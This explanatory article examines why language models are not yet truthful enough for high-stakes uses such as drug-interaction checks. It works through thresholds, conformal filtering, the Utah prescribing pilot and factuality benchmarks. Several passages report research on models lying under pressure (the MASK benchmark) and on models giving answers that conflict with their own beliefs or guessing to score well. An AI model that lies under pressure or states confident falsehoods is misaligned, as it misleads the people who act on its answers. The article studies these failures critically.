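# Why language models are not yet truthful enough for high-stakes decisions

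## What does it mean for a language model to be truthful?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers build one by adjusting billions of numbers until the program predicts the next word well in a very large body of text, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People mostly use them to draft text, write code and look things up, but courts, clinics, lenders and public offices also use them to draw conclusions from documents such as contracts, medical records and benefits claims.

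In a decision that rests on this kind of reading, the model takes in text and states something about the world, and someone acts on the statement. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) studied a small real case, in which people decided, with a model's help, whether a contract supported a legal claim. If the model's statement is false, the harm comes when someone acts on it. Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) argue in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* that the size of the harm depends on how a person reads, trusts and acts on the output. In the research they review, people tend to rely too heavily on wrong answers that sound confident. A decision is high-stakes when acting on one false statement can cause serious harm that is hard to undo.

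### An invented case

Suppose a hospital patient takes several medicines, including a blood thinner, and a doctor wants to add an antibiotic. The hospital pharmacist gives a language model the patient's record and medical literature, and asks whether the antibiotic is safe with everything the patient already takes. It isn't safe, because the antibiotic slows the breakdown of the blood thinner, which then builds up in the body and can cause internal bleeding. If the model answers "safe" and the pharmacist releases the drug, the patient may bleed before anyone checks the answer again.

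A pharmacist who asks a language model about a drug wants the truth. Researchers and companies measure and promise several different properties under names that sound like truth, and a model can have most of these properties and still give an answer that harms the patient.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A language model is truthful if it says only what is true of the world, whatever its internal state. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this for a question that asks for the value of a variable Y: the answer y is truthful exactly when Y = y. Here Y is whether the combination is safe, and the only truthful answer is "not safe".

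A truthful model doesn't have to know much. In a call for research on the subject, Owain Evans points out that a system can give vague answers, or refuse to answer, and still be truthful. Answering the pharmacist with "I don't know" (called abstention) is therefore truthful. A page of correct facts about the antibiotic is also truthful, even if it leaves out the one interaction that matters. Truthfulness only rules out false statements, so a useful model must also be knowledgeable and willing to share what it knows.

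Honesty means saying what the model itself represents as true, which may still be false. Friedl and colleagues formally define an honest answer as the most probable one according to the model's own picture of the world. Suppose that picture puts 55% on "safe" and 45% on "not safe". The honest answer is then "safe", which is dangerous to rely on because the model gives a 45% chance that it is wrong. The definition sets no minimum for how probable the best guess must be. It is attractive because a model can always meet it, whereas no model can know everything. Friedl and colleagues also prove that honest and truthful answers coincide once a model is capable enough and has enough information, but a pharmacist can't easily tell whether a given model has reached that point on a given question.

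A model can be dishonest and still say something true. Evans gives the example of a system that believes the Earth is flat but says it is round to do better on science quizzes. In the hospital example, the model might represent the drug combination as safe but answer "not safe" because warnings scored well in training. The answer is true and agrees with the literature, but the patient avoids harm only by luck, and the same tendency to warn could keep the next patient from getting a safe drug.

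It is not obvious what it means for a program to represent something as true. Suppose a model accurately predicts that a scientist would answer "yes" to a question and a layperson "no". Evans asks whether the model knows that the answer is "yes". In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) treat a model's answer to neutral questions as its belief, as a working rule, provided that it answers consistently when asked several times. They then pressure the model to say something else, for instance by asking for a press statement that would read better with a false figure, and compare the two answers. They count a statement that contradicts the belief as a lie, and a belief that contradicts the facts as an inaccuracy.

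Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest under pressure (−0.60). Those models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence about current ones. But the results still show that a model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other. Ren and colleagues also give a warning that still applies, that many tests presented as measures of honesty really measure knowledge. Their own benchmark compares statements with beliefs and beliefs with facts, whereas the pharmacist needs a comparison of statements with facts.

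*Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents* (2026) uses an even narrower definition of honesty. It treats dishonesty as a software defect, which occurs when a model that is supposed to report faithfully makes an explicit claim against its own judgement at that moment. The definition excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence, so a model that registered the interaction but left it out of its answer would pass.

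Company documents add to the confusion. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models uses "truthful" to mean that Claude sincerely asserts only what it believes to be true, which is honesty in the sense used above. According to *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, treats honesty and factuality separately. Someone who buys a "truthful" model for a hospital should ask whether the seller means that it is honest or that it is factually accurate.

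### Faithfulness, calibration and hallucination

Faithfulness is the agreement of an answer with a given source document. Slides from a Stanford course offer a handy test: a claim passes if a human reader would accept the sentence "According to this source, ..." with the claim filled in. (The slides call such an answer "grounded". Grounding also has a wider sense, a connection between a model's statements and the things or evidence they are about, and that is the sense that matters for the causes of falsehood.)

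Suppose an outside clinic prescribed a patient a blood thinner and nobody entered it in the hospital's record. A language model reads the record correctly and reports that the patient takes no blood thinner. The report is honest and faithful to the record, but it is false. Reading more carefully would not have helped, because the error was already in the record.

Suppose instead that a clerk typed a patient's dose as 50 milligrams when the patient actually takes 5. The pharmacist asks for a summary of the record, and the model writes that the patient takes 5 milligrams, the usual dose, which appeared many times in its training text. The summary is true and honest but unfaithful to the record, so the pharmacist never learns that the record contains a dangerous error.

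A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research* uses the standard example of a weather forecast. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it should rain on 30% of such days. A model could answer a hundred questions about drug interactions correctly but say it is "about 60% sure" of each, because 60% is its own internal estimate. Every answer would be true, honest and faithful to the literature, but the model would be badly underconfident. A pharmacist using it would waste a lot of time rechecking. The errors that hurt patients are in the other direction, such as 99% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time.

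Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so a reader cannot judge it from a single reply. It also does not require knowledge. If half the right answers to a set of yes-or-no questions are "yes", a model that always answers "yes, 50% sure" is perfectly calibrated but useless. Evans distinguishes the probability a model assigns to a string of words from the confidence it would express in the claim itself, and a pharmacist sees only the expressed confidence.

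A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation and receiving three different titles, all wrong. In the hospital, the model might summarise the record correctly and then cite a trial of 400 patients that found no interaction, when no such trial exists. Because a hallucination is a false statement, a single one makes the whole answer untruthful, even if the rest is correct. The other properties can still hold, since the summary is faithful to the record, the model may have no internal signal that the trial is invented, and one wrong answer among many does not spoil calibration. Less often, a model states a falsehood that is too absurd to count as a hallucination, such as a dose of minus five milligrams.

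Researchers do not agree on what "hallucination" means. Müller and colleagues cite a survey of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage, and a philosophical objection that the word suggests faulty perception when the model generates text without regard to its truth. Ren and colleagues exclude deliberate lies. The definition above depends only on the output, so it also covers the false report about the missing blood thinner, although a bad record caused it. The cause matters little to someone about to act on the answer but a great deal to someone trying to fix the model, and the place to look for it is training.

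### What each stage of training rewards

*Pretraining* comes first and teaches the model to predict text. At each position in a document, the model assigns a probability p to every possible next word. Training adjusts the model to give higher probability to the words people actually wrote, by reducing the sum of −log p for those words over the whole body of text. OpenAI notes that the sentences are not labeled true or false. Training therefore rewards the model for predicting both an old leaflet that calls the antibiotic safe and the correction that replaced it, each where it appears.

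The later stages, together called post-training, shape how the pretrained model behaves. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers collect examples of good answers, often written by people, and train the model to predict them in the same way. This rewards the model for matching the examples, so if a writer wrongly believed the antibiotic was safe and said so, the model learns to give the same answer. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) lists the copying of human mistakes among the known drawbacks of relying on human labels.

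*Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model using people's judgements of its own answers. In the usual form, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which one they will prefer, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The raters may be trained specialists, casual online workers or ordinary users, and developers can ask them to weigh truth alongside helpfulness and tone. In every case the reward depends on what raters think of the answer, so a false claim is rewarded as much as a true one if raters like both equally.

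*Training with verifiable rewards* replaces the rater with an automatic check. The developer runs the model's code against a set of tests, or compares its final answer with a known one, and rewards a match. Friedl and colleagues use a model that answers questions about weather reports. It gets a reward of 1 when its answer equals the measured temperature and 0 otherwise, so the reward depends directly on the truth. This works only for what has been measured. If no instrument recorded the sunshine, the reward cannot depend on whether the sun shone. In the hospital, a program can check whether the model copied a dose correctly, but it cannot check in advance whether this patient will bleed.

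### Truthfulness as a requirement of its own

None of these stages targets truth in general, and for a long time few people asked that one should. *Truthful AI* (2021), by Evans and colleagues, was the paper that set out truthfulness as a separate requirement. It started from the norms and laws that restrain human speakers, such as those against perjury, defamation and fraud, and discussed what should take their place when the speaker is a machine.

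In the paper's argument, a system is honest if it asserts a statement only when it believes it, undeluded if it believes a statement only when it is true, and truthful if it asserts a statement only when it is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but one that is only honest may assert falsehoods it believes. Checking truthfulness means comparing a system's statements with the facts, whereas checking honesty requires knowing what the system believes, which nobody could determine reliably in 2021. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. This standard covers lies without requiring proof of intent.

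This choice makes truthfulness harder to judge, because somebody must know the facts. In a call for research, Evans also concedes that the standard is demanding, since even the best human experts sometimes say false things, and suggests that a system might still count as truthful when it repeats an expert consensus that turns out to be wrong. That is a fair way to assign blame, but it does not help a patient who is given wrong information, so high-stakes decisions call for the stricter reading, truth about the world.

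### Three suspected causes

The same call, written when GPT-3 was a current model, already contains the outline of three explanations for why models fall short.

One possible cause of untruthfulness is weak grounding. A model that has only its training text has no information about the current weather in London or what a patient swallowed this morning. If this is the main problem, models need better access to records, instruments and other evidence, and perhaps a way to act on the world and observe the results.

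Another problem is that labels, which are judgements of whether a statement is correct, are scarce. More documents would not solve this, because somebody has to decide that "safe with this blood thinner" is false before training can discourage a model from saying it. Specialists are expensive and sometimes disagree, and Evans expected future models to make claims that people could not check at all.

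The remaining possible cause is how models are rewarded. Evans anticipated models that produce falsehoods most people approve of, such as popular misconceptions and comforting lies. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, add that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. To the extent that rewards are at fault, developers can fix part of the problem themselves, since they choose how to score a wrong answer to the pharmacist compared with "I don't know".

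## How truthful must a model be before a high-stakes decision can rest on it?

It depends on how much a wrong answer costs compared with no answer. Suppose a correct answer to the pharmacist earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L on average. That beats abstaining only when p is greater than

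t = L / (1 + L).

Kalai and colleagues call t the correctness threshold. They show that a penalty of L for errors creates the same incentive as a reward of t for abstaining. For example, if "I don't know" earns 0.9 of a point, a model should guess only when it is more than 90% sure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rule for balancing errors against declined answers.

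Suppose the model is 95% sure that the antibiotic is safe with the patient's other medicines, and that this confidence is accurate.

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold (t) | Average score for answering at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.90 |
| 9 | 90% | +0.50 |
| 99 | 99% | −4.00 |

L = 1 might suit a practice quiz for pharmacy students, and L = 9 a question where a wrong answer wastes a morning. L = 99 looks too low when a wrong answer could lead to internal bleeding. If a correct answer saves the pharmacist ten minutes of reading, L = 99 makes a bleed only as bad as losing about sixteen hours of a pharmacist's time. Raising L to 9,999 raises the threshold to 99.99%.

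A single value of L is also too crude, because a false "safe" can cause a bleed, whereas a false "not safe" usually means a second-choice antibiotic. The two answers therefore need different thresholds. Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) point out in *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* that the harm from even the same error can depend on how the information is used. A wrong birthday is mostly harmless, but not when a hospital uses it to verify a patient's treatment.

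Abstaining can also do harm, for example if a patient with a fast-moving infection has to wait. If the model loses *a* points for saying "I don't know", the threshold falls to (*L* − *a*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 99 and *a* = 9, it is 90% instead of 99%.

All of this assumes a calibrated model. A model that is "99% sure" but right only 80% of the time would lose an average of 19 points per answer at L = 99. Kalai and colleagues found this problem in practice when they tested four leading models. All four would have scored higher by always abstaining when each error lost 3 or 9 points, even though the instructions stated the scoring.

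### Errors in a long report

The threshold applies to one answer, but a pharmacist may want a full medication review containing fifty separate claims. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, and the errors are independent, the chance that all fifty are true is 0.99^50, or about 61%. About 39% of such reviews therefore contain at least one false claim. To reduce that to 1%, the error rate per claim has to fall to about 0.02%.

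Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found that errors accumulated in this way in short biographies written by GPT-4, a leading model at the time. Many of the individual claims were correct, but fewer than a third of the biographies were free of false claims.

Real errors are rarely independent. If the model misreads which patient a record belongs to, many claims in the report are false at once. The average stays at half a false claim per report, but the false claims are concentrated in fewer reports. At the extreme, a report's fifty claims are either all true or all false, so only 1% of reports contain an error, but every claim in those reports is false. Without any assumption about how errors are related, the share of reports containing a false claim could be anywhere from 1% to 50%.

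Checking a model's answers is less useful when the checker tends to make the same mistakes. Two independent checkers that each miss 1% of errors would both miss a given error only 0.01% of the time, but a second run of the same model may repeat the first run's mistake. The same mistake can also affect many patients, because a model that is wrong about one antibiotic can give the same wrong answer in every hospital that uses the model.

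### Answering only some of the questions

A model that abstains must be judged on both its *coverage*, the share of questions it answers, and its *risk*, the share of those answers that are wrong. This is called selective prediction. An operator can usually lower the risk by requiring more confidence before releasing an answer, but this also lowers coverage.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use two imaginary models to show how a single score can mislead. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, against 8% for the second, but it also gives correct answers to only 4.95%, against 72%. Neither comparison shows which model is better at abstaining when it would be wrong, because the second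 might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare models at equal coverage, meaning that each answers the same share of questions.

For a decision with known stakes, a formula in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines the two scores with the threshold:

average utility = coverage × (1 − risk − t).

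These scores use the rule above, rescaled so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and an error loses t. At t = 50%, the model that answers more often scores 0.32 and the cautious model about 0.02. At t = 90%, the model that answers more often scores exactly zero and the cautious model scores slightly above zero. At t = 99%, the cautious model only breaks even and the other scores below zero. A quiz app could therefore rightly choose the model that answers more often, and a hospital the cautious one.

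The share of questions a model can answer at a given error rate depends heavily on how its confidence is measured. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B, a small open model, on science questions. When the researchers ranked its answers by the average probability of their words, the model could answer only 0.9% of the questions at a 10% error rate. Ranking them by the model's own check of each answer raised that to 46.3%. Self-checking helps less when the model has learned the same misconception that a question tests. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, where the error rate when the model answered 80% of the questions fell only from 44.4% to 39.5%.

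A low average error rate can hide rare but severe errors. Suppose a hospital asks a model 10,000 questions, of which 9,900 are routine and 100 concern dangerous drug interactions. If the model gets ten of each kind wrong, its overall accuracy is 99.8%, but it gets one in ten of the questions about dangerous interactions wrong.

In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) found that a standard method for keeping average risk within a budget exceeded that budget in up to 47% of trials when the mix of easy and hard questions shifted moderately. Setting separate thresholds for groups of questions removed the violations for two small models on a science test, but it reduced the share of questions they answered by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of the two models answered no questions.

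### How many cases does it take to prove a low error rate?

Suppose a hospital tests the model on n independent cases that represent its real work and finds no errors. The hospital can then be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true error rate were e, the chance of finding no errors would be (1 − e)ⁿ, which equals 5% when e ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

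The hospital therefore needs about 3,000 labelled cases without an error to show that the rate is below 0.1%. It needs about 30,000 to show that the rate is below 0.01%, the error rate that matches L = 9,999. A single error in the first 3,000 cases raises the upper bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%. Someone has to establish the right answer to every case, which is expensive when the labels must come from specialists.

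The cases also have to be independent, because 3,000 questions about the same thirty drugs provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent ones. The rule applies separately to each group that matters. If dangerous interactions make up 1% of questions, a random sample would need about 300,000 questions to include 3,000 of them, so testers should seek them out.

Salem and colleagues saw no violations in 500 trials, but they note that this result is consistent with a true violation rate of up to about 0.6%. They also exclude any group with fewer than 30 labelled cases, because even a perfect record on a very small group cannot establish a useful limit.

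Practice can be far from these numbers, as a pilot in Utah shows. Doctronic's AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and the system then handles that class on its own. Drug Topics (2026) instead describes the rule as the first 250 requests altogether. Even if all 250 were free of errors, the rule of three would only put the error rate below 1.2%. Healthesystems describes a second phase in which physicians check the renewals of another 1,000 patients after they are issued. If physicians found no errors in either phase, the bound would fall to 0.24%, but any error found in the second phase could already have reached a patient.

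Doctronic also told regulators that its system matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, or all but four. With 95% confidence, the true mismatch rate is below about 1.8%. But those were urgent care cases, so they are weak evidence about prescription renewals.

The pilot has other safeguards. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the system must pass a case to a physician when it detects a possible drug interaction. This abstention rule is sensible, but it doesn't help when the system fails to detect an interaction.

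### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use labelled cases to choose a threshold with a statistical guarantee. In the basic version, the model answers a multiple-choice question with a set of options instead of just one, and the method makes the set large enough to contain the right option with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works.

A set of options is not much use to someone who asked for a paragraph. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, conformal factuality, adapts the idea to free text by deleting doubtful claims until the rest is likely to be entirely true.

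1. Collect n questions like those the model will face, called the calibration cases. Split each of the model's answers into atomic claims, short statements that a person can check alone, and label each claim true or false.
2. Give every claim a confidence score. One way is to have the model answer the same question five more times and count how many of the new answers support the claim.
3. For each question, find the lowest cut-off that leaves only true claims. An answer with a confidently stated falsehood needs a high cut-off.
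4. Sort these n cut-offs from lowest to highest. If the acceptable chance of an error is α, take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 questions and α = 10%, that is the 90th.
5. For each new question, delete every claim that scores below this cut-off and merge the rest into an answer.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. The new question also has a lowest safe cut-off, which is unknown. If the new question comes from the same source as the 99 calibration questions, its cut-off is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration cut-off, in which case the filtered answer contains no false claim. This argument requires *exchangeability*, which means that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities.

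By the same argument, the smallest α the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so a 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 calibration questions. That is fewer than the 3,000 required by the rule of three because the guarantee is weaker. It holds on average over possible calibration sets, whereas a hospital draws one set and keeps using it. In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments, which had only 50 questions per dataset, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across calibration sets. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a stricter alternative, which sets the answering threshold using an upper confidence bound on the error rate.

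Conformal factuality raised the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim to about 80%, while removing around half of the claims. On mathematics problems, removing about 10% of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers by around 15 percentage points.

But filtering can leave little of the answer. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) asked an older model how often people need a shingles vaccine. With a 90% guarantee, the filter deleted nearly the whole answer. Their own method kept almost all of it, but could guarantee only a 63% chance that it was free of errors. A patient may prefer the longer answer, but a clinic can't safely act on it without checking it first.

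An empty answer contains no false claims, so it passes the test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also measured how often filtering left anything, and whether what remained was enough to answer the question. They found that strict targets often produced empty or useless answers. For the pharmacist, a partly deleted answer could be worse than an empty one if the filter removes an uncertain warning about bleeding.

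The guarantee is also only as good as the reference that labellers check claims against. If that reference is a hospital record with a gap in it, the method guarantees faithfulness to the record but not truthfulness.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

The argument about ranks fails if new questions are harder than the old ones or come from a different population. Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge this, and also that an average guarantee can hide poor results for one topic or group of users. Cherian and colleagues confirmed the second problem when they found that filtered biographies were less likely to be correct for people who were probably rare in the model's training text.

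Chen and colleagues tested the filter on cases that differed from those used to calibrate it. They calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to claims from a different model. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target in some settings, with a large drop on mathematics. When they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, the share fell sharply. Adding enough similar falsehoods to the calibration cases brought the share back to the target, but the filter left many more answers empty.

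The guarantee can fail even when the model and the kind of question stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small models on a hard multiple-choice exam, aiming for answer sets that contained the right option 90% of the time. Between calibration and use, they changed only *temperature*, which controls how evenly the model spreads probability over possible answers, and *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The sets contained the right option 90% of the time when the settings matched, but only 64% on average, and 51% in the worst case, when they differed.

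Companies routinely change such settings to cut costs, and a hospital that reaches the model over the internet might never find out. Doula and Mühlhäuser show that an operator can restore the conformal guarantee by calibrating under every possible setting and using the most cautious threshold. This works only for settings the operator has tested. A hospital that relies on the guarantee should therefore keep the model version and settings fixed, continue labelling a sample of new cases, and recalibrate when anything changes.

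### An absolute limit or a comparison with people?

This mathematics does not determine how much error is acceptable. One approach is to set an absolute limit, such as no more than one false "safe" in 10,000 answers. Another is to require that the model do no worse than the human process it replaces.

Utah's officials have mostly described their pilot by comparing it with ordinary medical care. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* promises "the same safety and quality standards patients expect". The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) describes safeguards designed to replicate the standard of care. The Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighed the benefits of giving the system access to a patient's full health record against the information that clinicians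 usually have when they renew a prescription. The figure of 250 is the number of cases physicians must review and does not set a limit on acceptable errors.

The argument for comparing a model with the people who now do the work is that rejecting the model leaves their errors in place. Suppose pharmacists miss 1% of dangerous drug interactions and a model would miss 0.5%. An absolute limit of 0.1% would rule out the model, and pharmacists would miss 1,000 of every 100,000 dangerous combinations instead of the model's 500. Delay can also harm patients, who may go without their medicine if they cannot get a renewal in time.

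It is hard to compare a model fairly with human staff, however, because few hospitals know how often their staff are wrong, and agreement with staff is a poor substitute for accuracy. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended and wanted more information about the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Neither response shows whether a renewal was correct. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, whose system they were reviewing, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports, although the state has started an independent review.

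Evaluators can also easily compare the wrong things. Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a renewal is a chance to reassess the patient, adjust doses and look for side effects. If so, a system could match physicians on every decision to renew or refuse and still provide worse care.

A model with the same error rate as human pharmacists can still pose a greater risk. A thousand pharmacists make different mistakes, and colleagues catch some of them, whereas one model used in a thousand hospitals can make the same mistake in all of them before anyone notices. This is the best reason to add an absolute limit on severe errors, even for a model that outperforms the average pharmacist. Matching human performance still makes sense as a minimum, because it is hard to justify replacing a human process with a worse one.

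Even if a model only has to match human experts, proving that it does takes a lot of testing. If pharmacists miss one dangerous drug interaction in a thousand, the model would have to catch all of about 3,000 labelled dangerous interactions to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than they do.

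## How often do current models state falsehoods?

On hard factual questions that they must answer from memory, leading models in late 2026 give false answers about 2% to 22% of the time. Even 2% is far above the one error in 1,000 or 10,000 that might be acceptable in a dangerous decision. But researchers chose these questions for their difficulty, and a model's error rate depends heavily on what people ask it.

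### How AA-Omniscience works

The range comes from AA-Omniscience, a test that the company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as health, law, business and software engineering. An automated agent reads authoritative sources and writes questions with short, exact answers, such as a name, a date or a number.

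The agent then revises or discards weak questions. A question asking which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law had several possible answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It discarded a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer is a detail about one web page. The researchers wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They also tested the questions on models from many companies to make sure the final set was hard.

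The test is closed-book, so the model gets no documents, web search or other tools. It is instructed to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model then compares each answer with a reference answer and grades it as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not answered. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not answered.

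Automatic graders and reference answers can both be wrong. Jackson and colleagues chose a Gemini model as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried. Short answers are also easier to grade correctly than a page of prose.

Let *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* be the shares of questions that a model answers correctly, partially correctly, incorrectly and not at all. Artificial Analysis reports three numbers:

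- accuracy = *c*
- hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)
- net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*)

Someone about to act on an answer also needs to know *i*, the false-answer share, which equals the accuracy (in percent) minus the net score.

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it leaves out every question the model got right. In the original test, Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, answered 16% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 26%. It therefore gave false answers to 26% of the remaining 84%, or about 22% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.1, a much stronger model, gives false answers to the same share of all questions on the current version of the test, but its hallucination rate is about 69% because it gets far fewer questions wrong or unanswered in total.

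### Two models with the same net score

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which Artificial Analysis launched in October 2026, is the current version and leaves out questions that had become too easy. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The company has not listed scores for the newer Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2.

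Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it gave false answers to 22% of all questions. Argon is outside the top three on net score, so it scores no more than 46. Its hallucination rate is 4%, so its accuracy is at most about 48%, and it gave false answers to between about 2% and 4% of all questions. The table uses that maximum for Argon's accuracy and also shows what each model would score per 100 questions if each false answer lost more than the one point that the test deducts.

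| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Argon, if 48% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| False | 22 | 4.6 | 2.1 |
| Partially correct or no answer | 10 | 37 | 50 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% | 4% |
| Net score (an error costs 1 point) | 46 | 54 | 46 |
| Score if an error costs 9 points | −130 | +18 | +29 |
| Score if an error costs 99 points | −2,110 | −400 | −160 |

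Fable 5.1 and Argon tie on net score, but Fable 5.1 is the better choice when a wrong answer would do little harm and someone will check it anyway, such as when a lawyer wants the names of cases that might be worth reading. If someone will act on the answer, Argon is better, provided they can accept getting no answer to about half of their questions.

The net score gives an error the same weight as a correct answer (L = 1), a penalty that might suit a practice quiz. A hospital that chose the model with the highest net score would pick Carbon, but Argon does better once the penalty for an error reaches 9 points. At 99 points, all three models do worse than one that never answers. Fable 5.1 already does so at a little over 3 points.

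The models were tested under one set of instructions and not compared at equal coverage (the share of questions each one answers), so these scores don't show which model is better at recognising its own errors.

Models have improved quickly over the past year. When Jackson and colleagues published the first results in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8. Only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and gave false answers to about 49%. The best score has since risen to 54, and the real improvement is larger because most models score lower on the new version of the test than on the old one.

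Memorisation probably doesn't explain the rise. Artificial Analysis publishes some of its questions and keeps the rest private, and a model that had seen the published questions in training should do better on them. Across 86 models, the average net score on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points.

A bigger limitation is that few people would use a model closed-book for a serious decision. The pharmacist's model can read the patient's record and search the literature. Jackson and colleagues argue that knowledge still matters in such cases, since a model that doesn't understand an acronym will search for the wrong thing. Closed-book scores are also relevant when a model fills a gap from memory without disclosing it, as in the earlier example, where the model replaced a recorded dose with the usual one, but the scores can't measure how often this happens.

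### Prompts chosen because they cause errors

In October 2026 OpenAI reported results from an internal test that used prompts that tend to induce errors. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI’s Critical cyber threshold*, GPT-5.6 Terra made errors on 53.6% of the prompts at low reasoning effort, which limits how much a model reasons before it answers, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Terra, made errors on 16.7%. At maximum effort the new model's error rate was 4.3%, 18 percentage points below the old model's.

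OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* calls this benchmark result "a significant step up on factuality". InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports that OpenAI also cautions that the result is specific to the benchmark and may not carry over to everyday conversations.

The caution is right, because the same test result can go with different everyday error rates, depending on how common such prompts are. Suppose a model is wrong on 16.7% of error-inducing prompts and 1% of all others. It would be wrong about 1.2% of the time if error-inducing prompts made up 1% of what people ask, and about 4.1% of the time if they made up 20%.

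The way testers select prompts can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose two models each get 5% of everyday questions wrong, and their errors are unrelated. A tester who collects only the questions that the first model got wrong will find an error rate of 100% for the first model and 5% for the second, although they are equally reliable. OpenAI's test can't be that lopsided, since GPT-5.6 Terra got nearly half of the prompts right even at low effort. But companies do look for prompts that earlier models got wrong. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, includes a hallucination test based on cases that users flagged. If older models produced most of the flagged answers, newer models will look somewhat better than they are.

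The comparison between effort settings is more reliable because it involves one model and one set of prompts. Lowering the effort from maximum to low nearly quadrupled GPT-6.1 Terra's error rate. An operator who lowered the effort to save money could therefore make the model much less truthful.

OpenAI's larger models also improved in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores of 4.2% for that model and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark", each at its best effort setting. This may be a different test from the one used for Terra, so the 4.2% and Terra's 4.3% may not be comparable.

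### Ordinary questions

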